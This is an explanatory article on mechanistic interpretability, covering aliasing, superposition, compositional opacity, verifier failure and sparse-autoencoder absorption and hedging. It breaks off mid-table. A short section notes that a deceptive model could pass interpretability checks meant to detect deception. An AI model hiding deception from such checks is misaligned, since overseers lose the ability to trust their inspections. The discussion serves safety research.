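# Representation aliasing, compositional opacity and verifier failure in neural network interpretability

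## What it means to interpret a network, and the three ways it can fail

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are good enough, but it doesn't produce a description of how the finished network works. Interpretability is the attempt to supply that description. Mechanistic interpretability does this by examining the quantities inside the network as well as its inputs and outputs.

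Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that researchers know every weight exactly, can repeat every experiment perfectly and can alter any internal number at will. In a formal sense they understand each part, but not the system. They lack a higher-level account of which internal quantities stand for something and what the network does with them.

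### Activations, directions and concepts

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. The activation is a point in a space with one dimension per number. A single number in the list is often the output of one artificial neuron.

Some neurons come close to standing for a single concept, meaning a property of the input or of the model's behaviour that a person can name, such as "this is French". Interpretation would be simplest if every neuron did, but many are polysemantic, which means they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, describes how this led researchers to move from single neurons to directions. A direction is a unit vector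 in the space of activations. Its reading is the dot product of the activation with that vector, calculated by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results.

Behind the move stands the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that an activation $h$ is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions,

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly the concept is present. The best-known illustration, which *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) retells, is a component for the Golden Gate Bridge: when researchers strengthened it, the model fixated on the bridge. In its strong version the hypothesis covers every concept, in its weak version only some. Barez and colleagues count a fair amount of evidence for the weak version and a substantial list of counterexamples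 to the strong one, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. Even where it holds, a reading needs some care. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) warns against always taking its size as the amount of the property in the input, so a text with twice the reading for "French" need not be twice as French.

Researchers use directions both to read a model's activations and to change them. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on activations from labelled examples. A linear probe for "French" is in effect a direction that separates the activations of French texts from those of other texts. A steering vector is added to the activations to change the model's behavior. To make a model less inclined to flatter, for example, a researcher can collect activations from pairs of texts, one in which the assistant stands firm and one in which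 it gives in to the user. The researcher then subtracts the second text's activations from the first's, averages the differences across pairs, and adds the resulting vector to the model's activations while it writes.

Both methods need someone to choose the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder and decoder are

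$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}z + b_{\text{out}}.$$

The encoder turns the activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$, in which the function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining entry by its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{out}}$, and adds the results to give $\hat{h}$, a copy of $h$. Training pushes $\hat{h}$ towards $h$ while keeping the number of non-zero entries small. Each entry of the dictionary is called a latent (many papers say "feature"). A person or another language model then labels each latent by looking at the texts that activate it most.

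A circuit is a set of internal parts and connections that together produce some behaviour. It describes what the network does with the information that directions and latents identify. In a classic small example, a model should continue the sequence A B C A B with C. One attention head (a component that moves information between token positions) copies each token's identity into the position after it, so the position of C also carries a trace of the first B. A second head, working at the final B, attends to the position with that trace and makes C a more likely prediction. Neither head can produce this behaviour alone, so the explanation has to include how the second head uses the first head's output.

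### Three steps

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide this kind of work into decomposition, description and validation. A researcher splits the network's activity into parts, explains the parts and how they combine, and checks the explanation. The second step includes how the parts combine because labels alone can mislead. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, point out that if the activity is split badly, each description can be correct for its own part while the descriptions together are still uninformative about the whole network.

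Each step can fail in its own way. In the first, a part that looks like one concept may correspond to several, which is representation aliasing. In the second, parts that make sense individually may not add up to an account of what they do together, which is compositional opacity. In the third, the check itself may give the wrong result, which is verifier failure. Researchers know all three problems well, but these names are not an established set in the literature, so they need definitions.

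### Representation aliasing

Aliasing occurs when different concepts or combinations of concepts give the same reading on a direction, so we can't tell from the reading which is present. The word comes from signal processing, where two different waves can produce identical samples.

Two different situations fit this description, and a network with two neurons is enough to show both. Suppose it stores "French" along (1, 0), "legal" along (0, 1) and "poetry" along (0.6, 0.8). A text that is purely poetry, at strength 1, has the activation (0.6, 0.8). A text that is French at strength 0.6 and legal at strength 0.8 has exactly the same activation. This is exact aliasing, where two concept states produce the same activation. A method that uses only the activation cannot tell them apart and can at best guess the more common state.

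A third text contains French at strength 0.6 and nothing else, so its activation is (0.6, 0). The readout along the French direction is 0.6 for both this text and the poem, even though the poem contains no French. This is readout aliasing: the two activations differ in their second number, but the readout along the chosen direction does not include that difference. *Readout Representation* (2025) generalizes the idea by grouping together all the activations from which a given readout method extracts the same signal. Aliasing is harmful when such a group contains states that a researcher wants to distinguish.

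With three concepts in two dimensions, no single direction can respond to French and ignore both poetry and legal texts. The direction (0.8, −0.6), for example, responds to French and gives poetry a reading of zero, but it gives legal texts a negative reading, as if they were the opposite of French. Interference is the false reading that an active concept causes on another concept's direction. Here, changing the direction only moves the interference from poetry to legal texts. If just one concept is present at a time, a reader that uses this fact can always identify the concept by checking which of the three stored directions the activation lies along.

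Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, make this distinction precise. They separate linear representation (the activation is a weighted sum of concept vectors) from linear accessibility (a direction can read each concept back), and prove that the first does not guarantee the second. If at most $k$ concepts are active at once, the number of neurons needed to recover them grows roughly in proportion to $k$ for a non-linear method and to $k^2$ for a probe that uses one direction per concept. In the range between, every concept is recoverable but some directions give wrong readings. They also show that adding a threshold to the probe barely helps. The non-linear method in their comparison has to search for the simplest combination of concepts that would produce the activation. The bound applies to the worst case, and *Feature Superposition in Neural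 Networks* (2026) notes that average accuracy on typical inputs can behave differently.

Exact aliasing of whole prompts appears to be very rare in real language models. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in a standard transformer (the usual architecture of language models) with smooth components and random initial weights, different prompts give different activations at the last token with probability one, and that ordinary training preserves this. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same activations. The exceptions involve deliberate choices, such as giving two tokens identical starting vectors or rounding numbers coarsely.

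If no two prompts share a last-token activation, then any property of the prompt is in principle recoverable from that activation, and most of the aliasing researchers find there should be readout aliasing. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the difference between two activations is large or easy to read. It also concerns only the last token. An activation earlier in the text depends only on the text up to that point, so two sentences that differ only in their final word have identical activations before that word, and no method of reading those activations can tell the sentences apart.

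### Compositional opacity

Opacity is the case in which each part has an adequate explanation, but these explanations do not combine to explain what the parts do together. Gauderis and colleagues note that describing a component as "a mathematical function" is true of every component and useless. They reasonably ask that an adequate explanation of a part be detailed enough to reconstruct what the part computes, within some tolerance. For the whole, they start from compositionality, an idea usually credited to the logician Gottlob Frege, which requires that the meaning of the whole follow from the meanings of its parts and the way they fit together.

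Meeting the first standard everywhere does not guarantee meeting the second. Perfect explanations would meet both in one sense, because someone who could reconstruct every component exactly could connect the reconstructions and run them. But this person would only have rebuilt the network, and would be back in the position that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe, knowing every part without understanding the system. An explanation has to be short enough for a person to follow, which is why Gauderis and colleagues demand concision as well as accuracy. Short explanations leave out details, and omissions that are negligible for each part can be decisive when the parts are combined.

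Suppose that a researcher has found reliable latents for "dog", "man" and "biting", and all three are active. The labels are correct, but the researcher cannot tell from them whether the dog bit the man or the man bit the dog. A plain sum of concept vectors, the picture that *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes out formally, does not distinguish the two either, since a sum is the same in any order. A model that answers correctly must therefore also represent some link between each participant and its role, and a list of latents that omits this link does not describe the event.

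### Verifier failure

A verifier is any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores an explanation of a network. It may be a language model, a reconstruction test, an intervention on the network or a proof. A verifier can fail by accepting a wrong explanation (false acceptance) or rejecting a correct one (false rejection).

These definitions assume that an explanation can be right or wrong about a network's internal workings as well as its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. For example, two sorting procedures can produce the same result for every list without sharing any steps. A verifier that compares only outputs will accept either procedure as an explanation of the other, which is a false acceptance if the claim was about mechanism.

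False rejection gets less attention but is easy to produce. Suppose a researcher correctly identifies the part of a network that performs a task, then switches that part off to confirm the finding. If a second part can do the same work, the behaviour survives, and the test counts against a correct explanation. Barez and colleagues raise this problem for experiments that erase a concept from an activation, since the model may have been using the concept even if its performance does not change.

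The term "interpretability illusion" covers many cases of false acceptance. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) introduced it to describe neurons and directions in BERT, an early language model, that seemed to encode a clear concept when researchers examined them on one dataset but looked different on another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) extended the term to interventions on part of an activation.

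Sometimes several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well, a problem called non-identifiability. A verifier that relies on such evidence will accept explanations that cannot all be right. Even very small networks have proved hard to interpret. Researchers trained networks with a single hidden layer to carry out group operations, an abstract version of combining rotations and reflections. One account of the learned method was published in 2023 and a competing one in 2024. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, then found structure that neither account included.

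### How the names relate to established terms

The correspondence with existing vocabulary is loose, since several of the older terms name a cause or a symptom and not the failure itself.

| Failure | Step | Established terms |
|---|---|---|
| Representation aliasing | Splitting into parts | Polysemanticity (one unit responds to unrelated concepts); superposition (a proposed cause: more concepts than dimensions); confounding (another cause: concepts that occur together in the data) |
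| Compositional opacity | Explaining the combination | The binding problem (which property belongs to which thing); incomplete circuits |
| Verifier failure | Checking | Interpretability illusions (mostly false acceptance); non-identifiability |

### Why safety claims depend on this

Some developers and researchers hope to rule out dangerous capabilities by examining a model's internals, because behavioural tests can only show that such capabilities are present. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no circuit for deception, though one could exist in the other 70%. Even if the team examined every computation, its conclusion would be unreliable if the direction labelled "deception" represented something else, if parts that looked harmless separately produced deception together, or if a deceptive model would have passed the same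 test.

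## Why several concepts end up sharing a direction

A direction labelled "deception" may respond to other concepts too, and the explanation researchers discuss most is lack of room. An activation in a large language model contains thousands of numbers, but the model can write about far more things than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) points out that language models contain information about people with only modest public profiles, including several who worked on the paper, who presumably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens. A model is unlikely to have a separate neuron for each such person.

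Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* traces the idea's modern form to work by Arora and colleagues and by Goh on embeddings, the vectors that represent words and other inputs. Later, in 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained a very small network on artificial data, so they knew every concept in advance and could see exactly which direction training gave it.

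### A network that has to share

Their experiment compresses a list of numbers and then tries to restore it. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ concept strengths. A strength is usually zero, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the list by a matrix $W$ to get an activation $h$ with only $d$ numbers, fewer than $n$, and rebuilds the list from that:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

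Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction for concept $i$. Multiplying $h$ by $W^{\top}$ gives the reading of $h$ along each direction, $b$ adds a constant to each reading, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to bring $x'$ close to $x$, with larger penalties for errors on more important concepts.

Elhage and colleagues first trained a small network to represent five concepts of differing importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When the concepts were rarer, it represented more of them, in directions that were no longer all at right angles. Five equally important concepts, each active in 5% of inputs, formed a regular pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never represented more than two concepts, because a purely linear network gains nothing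 by storing more concepts than it has dimensions.

The smallest case, two concepts stored in a single number, shows why rarity matters. Each concept is independently present (1) with probability $p$ and otherwise absent (0). One option is to store the first concept and always guess that the second is absent, which is wrong with probability $p$. The other option is to store the first concept minus the second, so that a positive number means the first is present and a negative number means the second is. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero and both appear absent. That happens with probability $p^2$ and produces two errors, so the expected error is $2p^2$. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* shows that sharing the number therefore gives a lower expected error than dropping a concept whenever $p$ is below one half. At $p = 0.01$, the error is fifty times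 smaller (0.0002 against 0.01).

In this example, a ReLU can recover the first concept by keeping the positive numbers and ignoring the negative ones. A linear probe can't do this, and it explains only half of the variance in either concept, however rare the concepts are. So a poor score from a linear probe doesn't show that the network lacks the concept.

For larger networks, Elhage and colleagues split the expected error by how many concepts are active at once. When concepts are rare enough, almost all the error that matters comes from inputs with exactly one active concept. For those inputs, the ReLU removes every negative false reading without adding error. Positive false readings remain, but a slightly negative $b$ can push the small ones below zero, so the ReLU removes them too. The pentagon requires a negative $b$ because each direction overlaps positively with its neighbours. The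 trained network did have negative constants, and its concept vectors were longer to make up for what the constants subtract.

### Three concepts in a plane

The false readings have a simple formula. If the activation is a sum of concept directions $\phi_j$ with strengths $\alpha_j$, and each direction has length 1, then the reading for concept $i$ is

$$\phi_i \cdot h = \alpha_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_j \,(\phi_i \cdot \phi_j).$$

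The first term is the true strength and the rest is interference. Garg and colleagues call interference positive when it raises the reading and negative when it lowers it.

Now put three concepts in a plane at 120 degrees to one another:

$$\phi_1 = (1, 0), \quad \phi_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad \phi_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

The dot product of any two directions is −0.5 and concept strengths here are never below zero, so all the interference is negative. The table shows the calculation for five inputs, with no added constant.

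| Concepts present | Activation | Three readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First at strength 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| First at 1, second at 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three at 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readout recovers a single concept exactly, at any strength. When two concepts are present at equal strength, it identifies both correctly but halves their strengths. If one is much weaker than the other, the weaker one doesn't appear in the readout.

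This disappearance is readout aliasing, because the first concept alone at strength 0.8 would also give 0.8, 0, 0 after the ReLU. The activations still differ, since the first concept alone gives (0.8, 0) and not (0.8, 0.35). Someone who knew that at most two concepts were present could work out both strengths exactly from the activation.

The last two rows show exact aliasing. When all three concepts are equally active, their directions cancel, and the activation is the same as when nothing is present. More generally, adding the same amount to all three strengths never changes the activation. The network therefore produces (1, 0) both for the first concept alone at strength 1 and for the first at 1.5 with the other two at 0.5.

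Better reading directions help only a little. Two concepts in a plane can overlap and still be read perfectly because, as Garg and colleagues point out, the probe for one only has to be at right angles to the direction that stores the other. When the plane holds three concepts, such as French, legal and poetry, no probe can be at right angles to both of the other directions. If the three concepts' strengths vary independently and with equal variance, even the best linear readout misses a third of the total variance.

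### How small the overlaps can be

Real activations have many more dimensions, and there is much more room for directions that are almost at right angles. The Welch bound gives a limit. Among $n$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, with $n$ larger than $d$, the largest overlap between any two (ignoring its sign) is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}}.$$

For three vectors in a plane, this is $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$, so no arrangement does better than the 120-degree one. For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, it is about 0.035, or an angle of about 88 degrees.

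The bound is a minimum, and a given set of directions may overlap considerably more. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, note that vectors reach the bound only if every pair overlaps equally, which is impossible for more than $d(d+1)/2$ vectors. That maximum is three vectors in a plane and 295,296 in 768 dimensions. The bound changes little as more vectors are added, because it approaches $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.036 in 768 dimensions.

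An overlap of 0.035 is harmless when only one concept is active, but interference adds up. If 15 concepts are active at full strength, each may overlap by 0.035 with the direction for a sixteenth, which is absent. When the overlaps all have the same sign, the sixteenth concept gets a false reading of about 0.53, more than half of what it would show if it were present. When the signs are random, they mostly cancel and the typical false reading is nearer 0.14. A network can therefore store more concepts with fairly little added interference, provided that few of them are active together.

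Interference can affect a network's outputs as well as a researcher's readings. An attacker can make small changes to many unrelated concepts, choosing the direction of each change so that it leaks into the target concept. Elhage and colleagues tried this on their toy networks and found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. They were hesitant to say how much of real networks' vulnerability to adversarial attacks comes from superposition.

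"Toy Models of Superposition" also describes a network that had to compute the absolute values of 100 concept strengths with 40 neurons. Many of the neurons had a large weight for one main concept and smaller weights for a few others. Such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from its main concept, while its weaker activations would come from a mixture. A researcher who labels the neuron from its top examples will therefore miss the other concepts.

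### Why rare concepts are recoverable, and when that ends

Compressed sensing is the mathematical study of how to recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a shorter list of measurements. Here the long list contains the strength of each concept, and the measurements are the values in the activation.

If two different lists, each with at most $k$ active concepts, give the same activation, then their difference has at most $2k$ non-zero entries and gives an activation of zero. So if no group of at most $2k$ directions can cancel out, every list with up to $k$ active concepts has its own activation.

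In the plane, no two of the three directions can cancel, but all three together do. The argument therefore guarantees recovery only when a single concept is active. Recovery with two active concepts works in the example only because strengths are never negative. If they could be, the first and second concepts, each at strength 1, would be indistinguishable from the third at strength −1.

A usable guarantee needs a margin of safety, since real activations also contain noise. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write the condition as

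$$\lVert Av \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2k \text{ non-zero entries},$$

where the columns of $A$ are the concept directions and $\gamma$ is a fixed positive number. Directions that satisfy this stay a certain distance from cancelling, and a small error in the activation causes an error at most $1/\gamma$ times as large in the strengths. It is a stronger demand than keeping the directions well apart. Three directions in a plane can't be further apart than 120 degrees, and they still cancel.

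Randomly chosen directions usually meet the condition if the number of dimensions is at least some constant times $k \log(n/k)$. Because the total number of concepts, $n$, appears only inside the logarithm, the number of concepts that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions for a fixed $k$. However, Elhage and colleagues note that if each concept is active with some fixed probability, the number active at once, $k$, rises with $n$. The number that fits then grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, though the multiple is larger for rarer concepts.

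To find the strengths, the standard method picks the combination with the smallest total strength that would produce the activation. In the plane, the candidates for the activation (1, 0) include the first concept alone, with a total of 1, and all three concepts at strengths 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, with a total of 2.5. The method picks the first concept alone, which is right if concepts are rare but misses the other two if all three were present.

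When too many concepts are active, the sparsest combination that fits an activation may not be the true one, and the activation no longer determines which concepts are active. Simpler methods of recovering the concepts begin to fail when far fewer are active. A network's next layer has only a linear map and a non-linearity, which Elhage and colleagues note is far less powerful than the algorithms of compressed sensing, and a linear probe is weaker still. The resulting errors build up over several steps of computation, which is part of the problem of explaining combinations.

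### Sharing without a shortage of room

Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, but finding such neurons doesn't prove that a network uses superposition. A neuron can respond to several concepts even when the network has enough dimensions to give each its own.

The simplest way for concepts to share a neuron is to lie at an angle to the neuron axes. Suppose a two-neuron network stores "French" along (0.71, 0.71) and "legal" along (−0.71, 0.71). The first neuron rises for "French" and falls for "legal", and the second rises for both, so each neuron mixes the two concepts. But the two directions are at right angles, so the concepts don't interfere, and projecting onto each direction recovers its concept exactly. Elhage and colleagues note that a code can involve every neuron in every input and still have no superposition.

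We should expect several concepts to share a direction in some parts of a network. The layers of a transformer add their results to a running total, the residual stream, and Barez and colleagues explain that nothing in its design favours the axes of individual neurons. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The axes do matter inside the blocks that apply a function like the ReLU to each neuron separately, which gives us some reason to expect concepts to line up with them there.

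Concepts may share a neuron because of random initialisation, even when the network has enough neurons to give each concept its own. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes experiments by Lecomte and colleagues in 2024 on networks with at least as many neurons as concepts. The random starting weights sometimes placed two concepts closest to the same neuron. Training pressure towards sparse activations, or noise, then kept them there, although another neuron was free. In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer report a way of initialising and training toy networks that gave each neuron a single concept. In at least some limits, this did not seem to reduce performance.

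Concepts can also share a direction because one word form can have several meanings. Before processing any context, a language model represents the token "bank" with the same vector whether the text is about money or rivers. Arora and colleagues proposed that the vector for such a word is roughly a sum of vectors for its separate senses. Later layers can use the surrounding words to work out which sense applies, but a direction read before they do will respond to both. The same problem arises with words that exist in two languages, such as "die" in English and German.

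Concepts that tend to occur together can also end up sharing a direction. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network on six concepts in three pairs. The two concepts in a pair were always active together, but at unrelated strengths. When the concepts were very rarely active, the network kept six directions, with partners side by side. As they became active more often, the two directions in each pair merged. The network kept the sum of the partners and lost their difference, so it no longer recorded which was stronger. The network was short of dimensions, but the data determined which concepts merged. Concepts that never occurred together tended to interfere instead, often by pointing in opposite directions. This uses the limited dimensions efficiently, and it would also explain why the concepts that share a neuron are so often unrelated.

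Peng and colleagues observe that if two concepts always occur together in the data, no method could disentangle them from that data. They imagine someone whose window always shows a tree next to a sidewalk. That person could use a single word for both until a tree appeared on its own. A researcher's tools can also merge concepts that the network keeps separate. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) show in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* that a sparse autoencoder can combine concepts that often occur together, even when their true directions are at right angles.

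Finally, the direction may stand for one concept that the observer doesn't recognise. For example, a model that monitors a physical system might have a direction whose reading rises when a gas gets hotter, and also when somebody removes the wall between two different gases at the same temperature and they mix. A researcher who has never studied thermodynamics would probably call the direction polysemantic, with one meaning for heat and another for mixing. But both changes increase entropy, and the direction may track only that. Researchers can check by testing a case that the two-part label doesn't cover. When an ideal gas expands into a vacuum, it neither heats up nor mixes with anything, yet its entropy rises. If the reading also rises, that favours the single concept.

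Barez and colleagues say that concepts which matter to a model's computation but don't fit human categories remain little studied. This makes "unrelated" an awkward word in the definition of polysemanticity, since whether concepts count as unrelated depends partly on what the observer knows.

### The evidence in large models

Superposition can certainly happen. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, among others, replicated the basic toy results almost immediately. It is harder to establish whether superposition accounts for the polysemantic neurons of large language models. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and they suspected that the neat polygons were partly peculiar to their set-up.

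Superposition in a large model requires that its activations are sums of concept directions, that there are more of these directions than dimensions, and that the concepts can be read back from the activations.

There is decent evidence that the representations of concepts add. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave a vision network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both. The sum of the first two activations was close to the third. Photographs of a dog, a cat and the two together gave a similar result, and across ten further examples the effect was statistically clear in the activations and absent in the raw pixels. But two concepts would add in the same way if each had its own dimension, so addition doesn't show that concepts share a direction. Klindt and colleagues use "superposition" in an older sense, meaning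 only that the representation of a combination is the sum of the representations of its parts.

The best evidence for crowding comes from the output end of language models, where each token has its own vector. A model may have more than fifty thousand tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, so some of the vectors must overlap if the model represents all the tokens and not only the common ones. Liu and colleagues examined four families of open models and found what they call strong superposition: the models generally represent the rare tokens too, the vectors overlap, and the squared overlaps shrink roughly in proportion to $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, as the geometry of well-spread vectors predicts. But this evidence concerns tokens, which are known in advance. Nobody has a comparable list of the concepts that a model uses internally, or knows how long it would be.

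The evidence for internal concepts is less direct. Sparse autoencoders have extracted millions of directions from language models. Many are more specific than single neurons, and some change the model's behaviour when researchers alter them. Peng and colleagues reasoned that if a fixed set of concept directions exists, larger autoencoders should also find the ones that smaller autoencoders found. They tested this on two large models that turn text into vectors. About 70% of the directions from an autoencoder with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in every larger one, up to 131,072 latents. This is an encouraging sign of stable structure, but Barez and colleagues caution that methods of this kind can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition.

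A November 2026 survey concludes that in large language models superposition "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". That seems right for internal concepts, and perhaps a little too strict for output tokens. Stronger evidence would be a single decoder that accurately reads more identified concepts from one layer than the layer has dimensions. A long list of neurons with several labels each is much weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how many directions there are or how many concepts can be read accurately.

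How researchers should separate concepts depends on why they share a direction. If the concepts merely lie at an angle to the neurons, some rotation of the space gives each one its own axis, and the task is to find it. If there are more concepts than dimensions, no rotation can work, and researchers need a dictionary with more entries than the activation has dimensions. If two concepts always occur together in the training data, a bigger dictionary won't separate them, but examples of each on its own might. A direction that tracks entropy contains nothing to separate, so it needs a better label instead.

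## What sparse autoencoders separate and what they leave mixed

To train a sparse autoencoder, researchers adjust its encoder and decoder to make the following quantity small, on average over many activations:

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z).$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the use of latents. $S(z)$ is often the sum of the entries of $z$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The Top-K variant drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ highest-scoring latents, setting the rest to zero.

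The sparsity penalty is meant to undo aliasing. In the two-neuron example, a pure poem had the same activation as a text that was French at strength 0.6 and legal at 0.8. A dictionary with all three directions can reconstruct that activation from poetry alone or from French and legal together. Poetry gives the lower loss because its total strength is 1, while the pair's is 1.4. That is the right answer as long as poems are more common than texts that are French and legal at exactly those strengths.

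In this example the dictionary already has the right directions, but in practice training has to find them. The formula doesn't measure whether a latent stands for one concept, so training will tend to produce a latent that mixes two concepts if that lowers the error or the number of active latents.

### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Researchers have names for three ways in which this happens.

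Splitting occurs when a larger dictionary has latents for narrower concepts in place of a smaller dictionary's latent for a broad one. Peng and colleagues use pets as an example. If the dictionary has room for one latent in this family, its direction is mostly "pet", with a little "dog" and "cat". If it has room for two, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent responds to pets in general. If it has room for three, "pet", "dog" and "cat" can each have their own.

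In absorption, a general latent doesn't activate on some of the inputs it should cover because a more specific latent covers them. For example, the word "stone" starts with both "s" and "st". An SAE can represent this with two active latents, one for "starts with s" and one for "starts with st". It can also use the "st" latent alone, if that latent's direction already includes "starts with s". The reconstruction is the same, and the sparsity penalty is lower. But the latent labelled "starts with s" now activates on "sand" and not on "stone", and its label doesn't show the exception.

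In hedging, a latent includes part of a concept that has no latent of its own because the dictionary is too small. Suppose that 60 out of 100 recipes give an oven temperature, that oven temperatures never appear elsewhere, and that the SAE has only one latent for both concepts. A latent for "recipe" alone would omit the temperature from 60 reconstructions, while a latent for "recipe with an oven temperature" would wrongly add one to 40, so the mixed latent has the smaller error.

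### Why a mixture can be the best solution

Mencattini and colleagues treat the SAE as a compression scheme. The rate is the average number of active latents, and the distortion is the average squared error. They add a third quantity, polysemanticity, which is zero when every latent's direction matches one true concept. A latent that equally mixes two concepts with perpendicular directions scores 0.5.

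Their most general result follows almost directly from the definitions. A limit on mixing rules out some possible SAEs, so the best remaining SAE can't have a lower rate at the same distortion, or a lower distortion at the same rate, than the best SAE without the limit. The limit may leave both unchanged. To find out when it makes one of them worse, they use a simplified model in which concept directions are at right angles and each concept is either absent or present at strength 1. In this model, every active single-concept latent removes exactly one unit of error. A latent for two concepts removes two units when both are present, while still counting as only one active latent.

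They then work through the case of three concepts and two latents. An SAE without mixing has to leave one concept out. Call it $i$, and let $j$ be one of the two that it keeps. When two latents may be active at once, replacing the latent for $j$ with a joint latent for $i$ and $j$ lowers the error exactly when

$$P(i \text{ and } j) > P(j \text{ without } i).$$

$i$ has to be present in more than half of the cases where $j$ is present, just as oven temperatures appear in more than half of recipes. The paper derives similar conditions for a form of splitting in which one latent covers two concepts together and another covers only one of them.

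Mencattini and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence, not correlation, drives mixing, whereas earlier work by Chanin and colleagues explained hedging by correlation. Simple cases show the difference. If three independent concepts each appear in 60% of inputs, their correlations are zero, yet the joint latent has the lower expected error, 0.48 against 0.60. If instead concept $i$ appears in 1% of inputs, $j$ in 2%, and both together in 0.8%, their correlation is about 0.56, but the separate latent has the lower expected error because $j$ appears without $i$ in 1.2% of inputs.

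This conclusion depends on two restrictions in the model, which has no constant terms and requires a latent to contain each concept fully or not at all. Real SAEs usually have a constant in the decoder and can mix concepts in any proportion. In the first case, a constant containing 0.6 of the missing concept cuts the error to 0.24, and adding that concept to another latent then doesn't reduce the error further. In the second, mixing about 0.4 of $i$ into the latent for $j$ removes nearly a third of the error that $i$ causes. With both restrictions lifted, the best amount of mixing in these examples depends on the covariance of the two concepts, which brings back the correlation account.

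Whichever side is right, mixing is useful when concepts often appear together and latents are scarce. The dispute matters little for rare concepts, because a rare concept that appears in half of another's cases is strongly correlated with it. Mencattini and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with 20 concepts in six dimensions, adding a penalty on mixing. SAEs that mixed concepts less had more error or used more latents.

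### What the sparsity setting changes

If scarcity causes the mixing, one response is to let more latents be active. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, studied the effect in 36 SAEs trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. They treat both concepts and latents as sets of inputs. The concept "starts with s" is the set of tokens that start with "s", and a latent is the set of tokens that activate it. For each letter, they picked the most specific latent that was active on at least 70% of the tokens that start with it, and compared the latent's set with the letter's.

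In one SAE with about 4,000 latents, 40 of them active at a time, the latent for "s" failed to activate on 682 tokens that start with "s". A latent for the fragment "st" was active on 306 of these. In the Top-K SAEs, the general latent usually had a positive score on the tokens where it failed to activate, but $K$ other latents scored higher, so it stayed inactive.

As the number of active latents rose, the probability that the general latent was active when the specific latent was active went from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a shift from absorption to a stage in which the specific latent's cases fall within the general one's, and then to polysemanticity, where latents respond too broadly. A researcher who relaxes sparsity to reduce absorption can therefore end up with the polysemanticity that sparsity was supposed to prevent.

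Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed the dictionary size. They trained SAEs on an embedding model (a model that turns a text into a single vector) and looked for the latent that best matched "starts with a". The table shows how often that latent was active on inputs with four different beginnings.

| Latents in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
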